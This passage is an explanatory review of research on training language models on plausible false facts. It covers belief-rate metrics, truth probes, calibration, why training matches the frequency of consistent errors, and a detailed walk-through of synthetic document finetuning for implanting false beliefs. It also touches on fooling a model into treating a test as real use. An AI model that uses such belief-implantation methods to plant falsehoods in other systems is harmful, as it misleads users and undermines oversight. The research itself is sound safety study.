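# What happens when language models are trained on false but plausible facts

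## What counts as training on a false fact, and how the effects are measured

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its knowledge of the world comes from the text it was trained on, some of which is wrong. To study the effects of wrong text, researchers deliberately train models on it. They replace a true fact with a plausible false one, then measure what the model answers, how confident it is, and whether it has become less accurate about other facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes practical uses for false beliefs in safety research: a model that mistakes a test for ordinary use may reveal how it behaves when nobody is checking, and plausible falsehoods can overwrite dangerous knowledge.

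### How a model acquires a fact

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate the basic process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers recombines these lists, and the model then computes a probability for every token that could follow. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model receives the opening of a real passage and predicts the next token. An algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability if it saw the same text again. Afterwards developers usually finetune the model, which means training it further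 on a smaller, chosen set of text.

A language model rarely retains a fact after a single exposure in training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. The probability the model assigned to the correct words jumped after each exposure to a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model learns a fact when the exposures are frequent enough for the gains to exceed the forgetting. That fits an older observation in the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) that a model's performance on a factual question correlates with the number of related documents in its training text, and that removing those documents lowers its performance.

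Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without being given the information in the prompt. For example, a model uses parametric knowledge if it answers "350°F" when asked only what temperature to bake a cake at, but it doesn't need to if the prompt includes a recipe that gives the temperature. Factual recall means giving the correct answer when the prompt doesn't supply it.

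### False, random, outdated, fictional and new

The basic manipulation is a counterfactual substitution, which replaces a true fact with a false one of the same type. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) contains a simple example, in which "Germany–capital–Berlin" becomes "Germany–capital–Paris". Because both are cities, the sentence remains grammatical and its form doesn't reveal the error. The substitution is consistent if every mention of the German capital becomes Paris. If the capital is Paris in one document, Madrid in another and Oslo in a third, the substitution is random, and the text contains no consistent false alternative to Berlin. Ordinary slips and typing errors are closer to the random case.

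Outdated facts differ from false ones because they were once correct. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Pluto. People who learned that it no longer counted as a planet remembered both the old and new classifications, and understood when and why the change came. A false baking temperature, by contrast, was never correct. Fiction is different again, because a novel about Hogwarts is not presented as an account of real British schools. A model may still confuse fiction with fact, and Sutradhar and Roger test for this by having it complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of e. They separate famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts, from names they made up, such as the Ondari River, which the model cannot have seen before.

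The most consequential distinction is between facts that contradict what the model learned earlier and facts that are merely new to it. Clemente and colleagues sort incoming statements into familiar, novel and dissonant. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" is familiar to a model that already completes it correctly. A sentence about the mother tongue of Sylvan Myrthil, a person they invented, is novel. A sentence giving Darrieux some other mother tongue is dissonant, because the model has already learned a different answer. In their experiments, training on dissonant facts did far more harm to unrelated knowledge than training on novel ones.

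Much of the research on hallucination, in which a model fluently states falsehoods as fact, concerns only novel facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) finetuned a model on true answers to questions it could not previously answer correctly. They decided against using fake facts because they were concerned that these might behave differently from real ones. The later work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also examines the effects of new knowledge. The increase in hallucination that these studies report after finetuning may therefore not apply to a model that has learned a wrong temperature for cakes, and it might underestimate the damage. Fewer studies cover contradicted facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *Believe It or Not* that most earlier attempts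 to change a model's knowledge only added information.

### Three ways in

Researchers can introduce a falsehood by rewriting the training corpus. They replace the true version with the false one, either everywhere it occurs or in a chosen share of places, and train a model on the result, sometimes from scratch. A model trained from scratch has seen the true version only where the researchers left it in.

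Synthetic document finetuning starts from a finished model. Researchers write a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world where the false claim is true. Another language model then turns this description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar documents, all written as if the claim were true. Finetuning on these documents has to work against whatever the model learned in pretraining.

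Weight editing changes the model directly, without training documents. An algorithm searches for the place in the network that links a subject to its attribute, then changes the weights there to link the subject to a new attribute. Each edit covers a one-sentence claim, so Slocum and colleagues had to split their universe contexts into single sentences to compare this method with the others.

For comparison, many studies also include a model that reads the false claim in its prompt but whose weights are unchanged. Sutradhar and Roger combine prompting and finetuning. They finetune one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each under a tag that names the fact, hoping that the model will then treat any new fact in that tag as its own knowledge.

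### How false is the fact?

Slocum and colleagues group their false facts into four plausibility classes by how hard they expected each would be to implant. Two of the classes depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends.

| Plausibility class | Example | Relation to earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | No training text contradicts it |
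| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds technical and plausible; conflicts with world knowledge on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science or history |

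The top row differs from the others because a false event from after the cutoff contradicts what happened in the world but nothing the model has learned. Under Clemente and colleagues' distinction, it is therefore a novel fact. The original model may even favour the false version, because Slocum and colleagues built this class from surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and a version in which the surprise never happened often seemed more likely before any training. A high score in this class therefore has to be compared with the original model's score.

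The running example will be one of Slocum and colleagues' false facts, that bakers heat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) for a cake, where the usual figure is 350°F (about 175°C). It comes with other bad advice, including frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. They classify it as egregious, along with a claim that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall. Someone who never bakes might well disagree. The classes are heuristics, and a class average can hide large differences between facts.

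### Recall accuracy and belief rate

Recall accuracy is the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly from knowledge stored in its parameters. Gekhman and colleagues score by exact match, counting an answer as correct only if it is the expected string. This is a little too strict. They checked 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were plainly wrong, while the other 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or were broader or narrower than it.

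Testing a fact with a single prompt can also mislead, because the wording affects the model's answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they called the fact Unknown. Otherwise they called it Known and gave it one of three grades. The middle grade included the capital of Toledo District in Belize, for which the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.

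A model trained on a false fact can answer wrongly without repeating that falsehood, so measuring accuracy against the truth is not enough to show whether it learned the falsehood. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* scores answers against both the true and the false version. After training, the model gave neither answer for 37.2% of the facts it had not previously memorised.

Essays, recipes and computer code are harder to match than short answers, so researchers use a second language model as a judge and report a belief rate, the share of responses that side with the implanted fact. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, the judge receives the question, the response, and descriptions of the true and false worlds. It decides which world the response fits or labels it "ambiguous". On open questions, the researchers exclude ambiguous responses from the count. If the judge assigns 40 of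 100 responses to the false temperature of 450°F and 10 to the true temperature of 350°F, and finds 50 ambiguous, the belief rate is 80%, although only 40% of all responses endorsed the false temperature. Sutradhar and Roger also report a belief rate, but it is not interchangeable with this one because it measures the share of responses that act on the fact, and they score as a failure any response that names the prompt as its source.

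The judge's instructions also affect the results. Slocum and colleagues ask models about indirect consequences of a fact, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. An answer about safety rules that fits the real world and mentions nothing specific to the false one is scored as consistent with the true fact, but a budget estimate that mentions no distinguishing details is scored as ambiguous. This difference is unlikely to distort comparisons between models on one task, but it may account for part of any gap between the two tasks.

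### The truth probe

A model might repeat a claim while something inside it still marks the claim as false. To look for such a mark, researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers while it processes a text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed models plain statements of known truth value, such as sentences placing a city in a country, and recorded the activations at the end of each. The simplest of their probes takes the average activation over true statements, $\mu^+$, and the average over false ones, $\mu^-$, and treats the difference as a direction:

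$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation for a new statement, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A result near 1 means the activation lies on the side of the true statements.

Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression to train a similar probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to their implanted facts. They then applied it to both answers to a question about each implanted fact. The cake claim scores on such a question only if the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

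Researchers dispute whether these probes detect truth. Early ones failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something correlated with truth, such as how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark addressed this with negated sentences, in which a probable completion can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, their largest model rated France the most probable country. They found evidence of a more general truth direction in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also finds consistent directions only in capable models, and acknowledges that the probes may not measure truth itself. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction changes with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, and a probe can do no better than guessing when the task requires counting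 over a list of more than two items. Confusing probability with truth is a particular concern here because training on thousands of documents about 450°F makes the sentence probable whether or not the model treats it as true, so a probe that responded to probability would indicate success either way.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its actual rate of correct answers, so that of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The confidence may be a probability computed from the model's output or a percentage that the model states. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out as follows. Divide the range of confidence from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins, sort the $n$ answers into them, and compute

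$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take 100 answers that fall into two bins. In one, 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80; in the other, 40 answers have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Zero would be perfect.

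Researchers choose the number of bins. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 as the usual number, and changing it can change the score, according to *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Averaging within bins can also hide damage. Suppose a bin with a confidence of 0.7 holds equal numbers of untouched facts, all answered correctly, and damaged facts, answered correctly 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7, so it contributes nothing to the error. In experiments with false facts, it is therefore better to compute the error separately for the facts the researchers changed and for the rest. The formula also needs a fixed standard of correctness, because a confident answer of "450°F" can be wrong about the real world and still match the implanted fact.

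### Why "belief", and why some object

Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes something when it acts the way a believer would. Others in this field use the word in much the same way, for a model that consistently answers and acts as if a claim were true. This definition applies whether or not the model has inner experience.

One objection is that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains, and a model might likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) develops a more careful objection, which grants that models represent the world but denies that this is enough for belief, since many representations are not beliefs.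 A belief is the kind of state for which truth is the standard of correctness, and it remains an open question whether language models have any such states.

The behavioural definition avoids this dispute, but it is useful only if it predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked about every case in 16 ways, from a plain probability to a bet at stated odds. Then they checked whether one number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time; for weaker models it did much worse. This is good evidence for using the word "belief" about strong models. It gives less support for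 using the word about implanted facts, which Smolin and Wilder did not study and which researchers often test on small models. The main results of Sutradhar and Roger, for example, come from a model with 8 billion parameters.

The objection most relevant to these experiments is that models' beliefs may be unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that it is often useful to say models have beliefs, but argues that those beliefs depend far more on context than the beliefs of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that answers "450°F" once may only be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues therefore treat belief as a matter of degree, which they call belief depth. They check whether the model uses the implanted fact in tasks that never mention it, whether it maintains the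 claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for things it learned normally.

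## Why training does not filter out consistent errors

It is natural to hope that a model trained on a mixture of true and false text will come to favour the true part, since true statements agree with one another and false ones often don't. The training objective doesn't ask for this. During pretraining, the model minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

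$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log q(x)]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of text in the corpus and $q(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a text $x$. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the text that the corpus contains. No term in the formula refers to the world outside the corpus.

Suppose that 70% of the cake recipes in a corpus call for 350°F and 30% for 450°F, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives 350°F a probability of $q$ and 450°F the remainder, its average loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A model that gave 350°F a probability of 1 would have infinite loss on every 450°F recipe. The model therefore minimizes its loss by frequency matching, or giving each version a probability equal to its share of the corpus. Kalai and colleagues describe the optimal base model, the model produced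 by pretraining, as one whose distribution equals that of its training text. They list copied errors among the causes of hallucination, under the programming phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

Real models come close to this when two versions are equally common. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 XL, an older open model, on short biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that differed in one item, such as the university they attended. After training, the model gave the two competing answers probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.41. The researchers also decoded the model's provisional predictions at each layer and compared them with those of a model trained on only one biography per person. Both models' predictions became more certain at the same pace until layer 40, close to the output. After that,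 the comparison model's predictions continued to become more certain, while those of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain.

### The compression hypothesis

A model that reached the lowest possible loss would match the frequencies in its training corpus. A model with limited capacity and training may learn some parts of the corpus better than others, which could favour the truth. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (March 2026), Krestnikov proposed that this favours the truth when the errors are irregular.

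The argument relies on a standard equivalence between prediction and compression. A compressor that uses a model's predictions needs $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits to store a text $x$, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as shortening the stored corpus. The minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, then ranks explanations of a body of data by their total length,

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

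where the first term is the length of the explanation and the second is the length of the data once the explanation is known.

In a corpus of solved algebra problems, one short rule for multiplying out brackets can account for all the correct solutions. If the wrong solutions contain random slips, with 12 equally likely ones per problem, specifying the slip takes about 3.6 extra bits ($\log_2 12$) for each wrong solution. If they all follow one false rule, that rule needs to be specified only once. A model with limited capacity should therefore learn the correct rule more readily than the random slips, but not more readily than an equally simple false rule.

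Earlier research on classifiers, networks that assign a label to each input, seemed to support the same conclusion. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks tolerated many wrong training labels, even when some wrong labels were more common than others, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that, among errors that depend only on an example's true class, the most harmful are those that give every mislabelled example of a class the same wrong label. Performance then breaks down once half the labels are wrong, whereas with evenly spread errors the breaking point depends on the number of classes.

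There is a simpler explanation for these results. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong at random, the correct label still has 20% of the examples, while each wrong label has about 9%. A classifier that only picked the most common label would be right every time. Training may filter out random errors because they are hard to encode, or only because they are split among many wrong labels. An experiment on language models has to separate these two explanations.

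### Measuring a preference for truth

Krestnikov built such an experiment for a later version of the paper. The main models are small transformers, the standard design for language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (weights). They start from random weights and train on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct solutions don't outnumber wrong ones. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains a one-off slip and ends, for example, in 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type follow the same incorrect rule. For brackets, the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5.

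The measure is the share of probability that falls on the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_{f \in F} P(f)}$$

Here $c$ is the correct solution and $F$ is the set of all false solutions that the error generator could have produced for that problem. A frequency-matching model scores exactly 0.5, because half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. The score doesn't depend on how the model divides the other 0.5 among the false solutions. It may have memorised the particular error in its training text and put all of the 0.5 there, or it may have learned only that some error occurs and spread the 0.5 over $F$.

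Pair accuracy, a more common measure, gives a very different result. It compares the correct solution with a single false one and counts how often the correct one is more probable. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors and the model matches frequencies. The correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and each error has about 0.04, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the errors together are as probable as the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, there is only one false solution, also at 0.5, and pair accuracy falls to chance. Pair accuracy would therefore indicate a strong preference for truth in the first case and none in the second, although the model matches frequencies in both.

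The March version of the paper relied on pair accuracy. In its main comparison, the smallest model scored 83.1% against random errors and 47.2% against consistent ones.

Pair accuracy is useful in practice because a model usually produces one of its more probable answers. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained with random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% for those trained with a consistent false rule. For differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%. Consistent errors harm the answers a user sees more than random errors do, but this alone doesn't show that training favours the truth.

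### What the share shows

The two measures diverge most in the smallest models. Both columns below concern random errors.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Share on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Only the largest of these models shows a preference for the correct solution, with a share 9 points above what frequency matching predicts. A small model often can't work out the correct solution and spreads probability over many wrong ones, so the smaller models' low shares aren't evidence that they prefer errors. In a related control, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without false solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. So although the experiment finds no preference below 86 million parameters, it could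 easily have missed one.

Other versions of the experiment suggest that the threshold is not a fixed model size. When each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share already reached 57.6% at 12 million parameters and was 59.4% at 86 million. These figures and those in the table come from small sets of problems. A further series used 500,000 texts, each with an even chance of being correct, and tested the models on problems absent from training. On solutions of equal length, the share was only 45.5% for the 86-million-parameter model. It rose clearly above one half only in models built on the newer Qwen3 design, at 56.8% with 418 million parameters and 54.9% with 474 million. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters gave an inconclusive 51.2%. The preference for correct solutions over random errors also appears at 3.08 billion parameters,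 the largest size in the series, although even models of this size were trained on less than half of their corpus.

Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the 86-million-parameter model scored higher than it would have by matching their frequencies in the training data. With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching predicts 20%, and the model scored 36.1%. Differences in length explain some of this 16-point excess, which shrank to 11 points when all solutions were equally long.

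Against a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Length may explain some of this apparent slight preference for the falsehood, because the false solutions were on average about half a token shorter. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable. For solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In the larger series, it stayed within about two percentage points of 50% at every size up to 474 million parameters.

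The model's preference depends on how often each kind of solution appears in training. When 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in only 27.8% of pairs. When 20% were correct, it did so in 9.6% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair test here because there is only one false solution, so probability is not split among several.

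The false rules didn't have to make sense together, either. In one condition, every addition was one too high and every subtraction two too low, so subtracting a number no longer undid adding it. Pair accuracy was 49%. Although this system is mathematically incoherent, the model can predict each wrong answer from the problem. In these experiments, "consistent" means regular enough to predict, which is a weaker condition than logical consistency.

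### What happened to the compression explanation

If compression were the mechanism, the preference for truth should grow as the false system becomes longer to describe. The March version reported this pattern. Krestnikov gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten.

The share does not rise in this way. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Frequency matching explains why pair accuracy jumps between one rule and two. With two rules, the false half of the probability is split into two quarters, while the correct solution stays at one half and is therefore more probable than either false one.

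Another series lengthened the description of the false system in four steps, starting from a single rule. At 86 million parameters the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, again without a rise. Krestnikov had also measured how well gzip, a file compressor, could shrink the correct and false solutions. Across nine conditions, a larger gap in compressibility went with higher pair accuracy, but adding false rules increases both. Across the five multi-rule conditions, including the one-rule case, the gap correlated negatively with the share, though with so few points this could be chance. He withdrew the claim that the experiments measure compression at work and kept compression only as one possible interpretation of the difference between random and consistent errors.

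A better-supported explanation is that the model has to be able to predict which error will occur. To test this, Krestnikov generated false answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten numbers from a fixed table to the true product. A selector computed from the problem determined which number to add. When the selector depended on a single digit, a model could learn to predict the error, and the share on the correct answer fell to about 7 points below one half, compared with about 5 points above when errors were unpredictable. When the selector depended on two or three digits, the models learned it less well and the share rose back to one half.

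This suggests that predictability is the cause, but doesn't prove it. The two corpora contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying arithmetic. The correct answer also remained more probable than the false answer the selector picked, with about 65% of their combined probability. A share below one half may therefore reflect weaker confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false one.

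The series with false systems of increasing length produced one exception. Its first step used a single consistent rule, so the share should have been near one half, but it was higher at every size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% at 86 million parameters. A regular false rule might still be harder to calculate than the true one, which would give the truth an advantage, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Models showed no preference between the truth and a consistent falsehood for most of the false rules in the study, but other rules could behave differently.

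### Swapping names in Wikipedia

A model can use rules to derive the right answer in arithmetic, but it mostly can't do this for facts about people and places, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. He made two corpora, replacing names, dates and other entities in half of the text of each. The first used random replacements, and the second used a single global mapping that always changed Paris to Tokyo. In the second corpus, one article would place the Louvre in Tokyo and another would place the French parliament there.

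The main Wikipedia results are given as pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the original paragraph to a false version. The test used 2,000 pairs held back from training. With the global mapping, the models preferred the original in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, depending on their size. This figure can be compared with chance because each paragraph has only one false version, and it matches the result for arithmetic. With random replacements, the models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. This can't be compared with chance or taken as a preference for truth, because a model that only matched frequencies would score close to 100%, since the false half of the probability is spread over an enormous number of possible paragraphs. Krestnikov therefore doesn't interpret the 70%.

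Computing the correct name's share of the probability instead had the same problem, because paragraphs with a single replaceable name had an average of 2,764 false alternatives. Even models trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name between 1.7% and 5.6% of the probability, compared with an ideal of 100%. For the global mapping, the share was usable only on 25 paragraphs where both versions had the same length. It averaged 52.4%, compared with about 70% for models trained on unaltered text. The Wikipedia experiment thus supports the claim that small models don't resist a consistent swap of names, but it leaves open whether they resist a random one.

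### From arithmetic to facts about the world

A model with 86 million parameters trained on 20,000 paragraphs has learned very little, and a corpus that is half false is unlike any that developers use. Some evidence suggests that larger models also learn consistent falsehoods about real places. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false capitals, and the models then chose the false answer to 95.8 to 100% of direct questions. But they compared this with truthful training, so the study doesn't show how training on random errors would have affected the answers.

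There is also a reason to expect truth to have a smaller advantage outside mathematics. A correct solution follows from a rule that also covers thousands of other problems, but no rule lets a model work out that the capital of France is Paris. The model has to memorise "Paris" just as it would have to memorise "Tokyo". It can therefore come to favour an isolated true fact over random alternatives because the fact is repeated, but not because the fact follows from a general rule.

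Facts about the world are seldom isolated, though, and a false one may conflict with related facts. Krestnikov tested this in the March version by adding observations to the consistent condition. Under the false rule that a × b equals a × (b − 1), the text predicted 40 items for 10 × 5 and then reported that someone had counted 50. These failed predictions didn't restore a preference for the correct rule. The prediction was always short by exactly the first number, so a model could learn the discrepancy as another regularity. In another condition, a false result fed into a check that used a different kind of mathematics. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, and the model with 86 million parameters did so in 60.5%. Conflict with other knowledge can apparently push a model towards the correct answer when the model can't reduce the conflict to a simple pattern,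 although nobody has confirmed this result with the share.

Real text also contains clues about who is speaking, which matter because cross-entropy rewards matching frequencies in context. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on equations in which each operator had two meanings. For example, one operator turned 3 and 2 into 5 under one meaning and into 1 under the other. For each operator, the researchers randomly chose one meaning to call true. Each equation began with a tag for its source. Some sources used the "true" meanings at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%.

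The models represented both answers internally. From the activations just before an answer, a simple classifier could recover the "true" result at least 91% of the time and the "false" one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of source the equation came from. It could recover control answers from unrelated operations less than half of the time. When the reliable sources formed a recognisable group, the model also extended a source's reliability to an operator it had never seen that source use. So the model had learned which answer to expect from which source. Since the labels were arbitrary, it couldn't have learned which answer was true in any deeper sense. Joshi and colleagues made both meanings of an operator equally easy to compute, and leave open whether truth is simpler to model in real text.

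Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that an internal signal for falsehood can arise when false statements appear together in training data. They trained small models from scratch on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false, where each false statement gave its subject a random wrong attribute. If the first statement is false, a model can lower its loss by expecting the second to be false as well. In the basic version, the models memorised the usual attributes within about 1,000 training steps. They developed activations that separated true from false statements only after about 7,500 steps, and then became less confident of the usual attribute after a false statement. A version with real-world facts, such as where a person worked, showed the same sequence. Falsehoods also cluster somewhat in ordinary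 text. In a collection of news articles with factuality labels, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict.

In this experiment, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with the subject. If a corpus replaced Paris with Tokyo almost everywhere, the same mechanism would presumably classify Tokyo as true and an occasional mention of Paris as an error.

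Models can also learn to give more weight to a source that agrees with the majority. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on invented biographies that two sets of made-up newspapers reported differently. For some people, additional neutral texts supported one version or the other. For the rest, each version appeared in a single report. When the additional texts supported both sets of newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference between the two versions for people with single reports. When they mostly supported one set, the model favoured that set's version for these people too, although neither version was more common. Training can thus teach a model to discount errors from a recognisably unreliable source, but a falsehood that appears in every kind of text throughout the corpus provides no such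 clue.

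## How synthetic documents teach a model a false fact

A model that has already read many recipes calling for 350°F is harder to mislead than one trained from scratch. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) tries to overcome this by training the model on a large new corpus that consistently gives 450°F. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and Slocum and colleagues refined it six months later.

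### Writing the documents

The process begins with the universe context, the description of the false world. In the cake example, bakers in that world also add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. Stating only the temperature would leave open questions such as how long the cake takes and why it doesn't burn. The context answers such questions in advance, so that thousands of separately written documents can be consistent. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, for which the documents would need to be consistent about whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

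A language model then condenses the context into key facts, one of which might be that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that could mention it, such as a textbook or a news article. It turns each type into specific ideas, perhaps a textbook chapter on oven settings for apprentice bakers, and writes one or more full documents for each idea. Finally, it criticises and rewrites every document, removing leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any sentence that gives the true version of the fact.

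Each of these stages multiplies the number of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used the method to train a model to output a particular marker, started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas became between one and ten documents. Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens, so a corpus of 40,000 has about 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, can write a corpus of that size for about $80.

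Wang and colleagues originally reported that the rewriting stage greatly strengthened the implanted belief, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it, and rewriting removed the contradictions. In those experiments, the rewritten documents looked more artificial to the models that rated them, yet they taught the facts better, apparently because they were more consistent. Once the bug was fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that one round of rewriting helps but a second doesn't.

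Wang and colleagues compared genuine news reports of events after a model's knowledge cutoff with synthetic documents about the same kind of events, using equal numbers of tokens. The synthetic documents taught the model as well as the real reports did, and sometimes better.

### Training on the documents

Slocum and colleagues mostly work with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Meta developed and finetuned for conversation. They continue training it on documents, as in pretraining, rather than on conversations in which an assistant recommends 450°F. If the model later recommends 450°F to a user, it has used in conversation a fact it learned from documents.

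The original weights stay fixed during this training. The researchers add a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, to the model's weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r is the adapter's rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. Both teams use a rank of 64, so the adapter for a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns contains about 1 million numbers, compared with 64 million in the matrix.

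Even an adapter of rank 1 can implant a fact, although Slocum and colleagues had to train on the documents ten times instead of once to get strong results. Adapters mainly save computation. Wang and colleagues implanted egregiously false facts in Llama 3.3 70B more successfully when they trained all of its weights instead of using an adapter.

Conversations can replace the documents. In a training conversation that Slocum and colleagues generated for the cake fact, a user asks for sources for a baking course. The assistant calls 450°F an established standard and cites a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*. Conversations worked as well as documents as long as the model was trained to predict the user's messages too. Training only on the assistant's replies, as is usual, was less effective.

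### Keeping the fact out of unrelated answers

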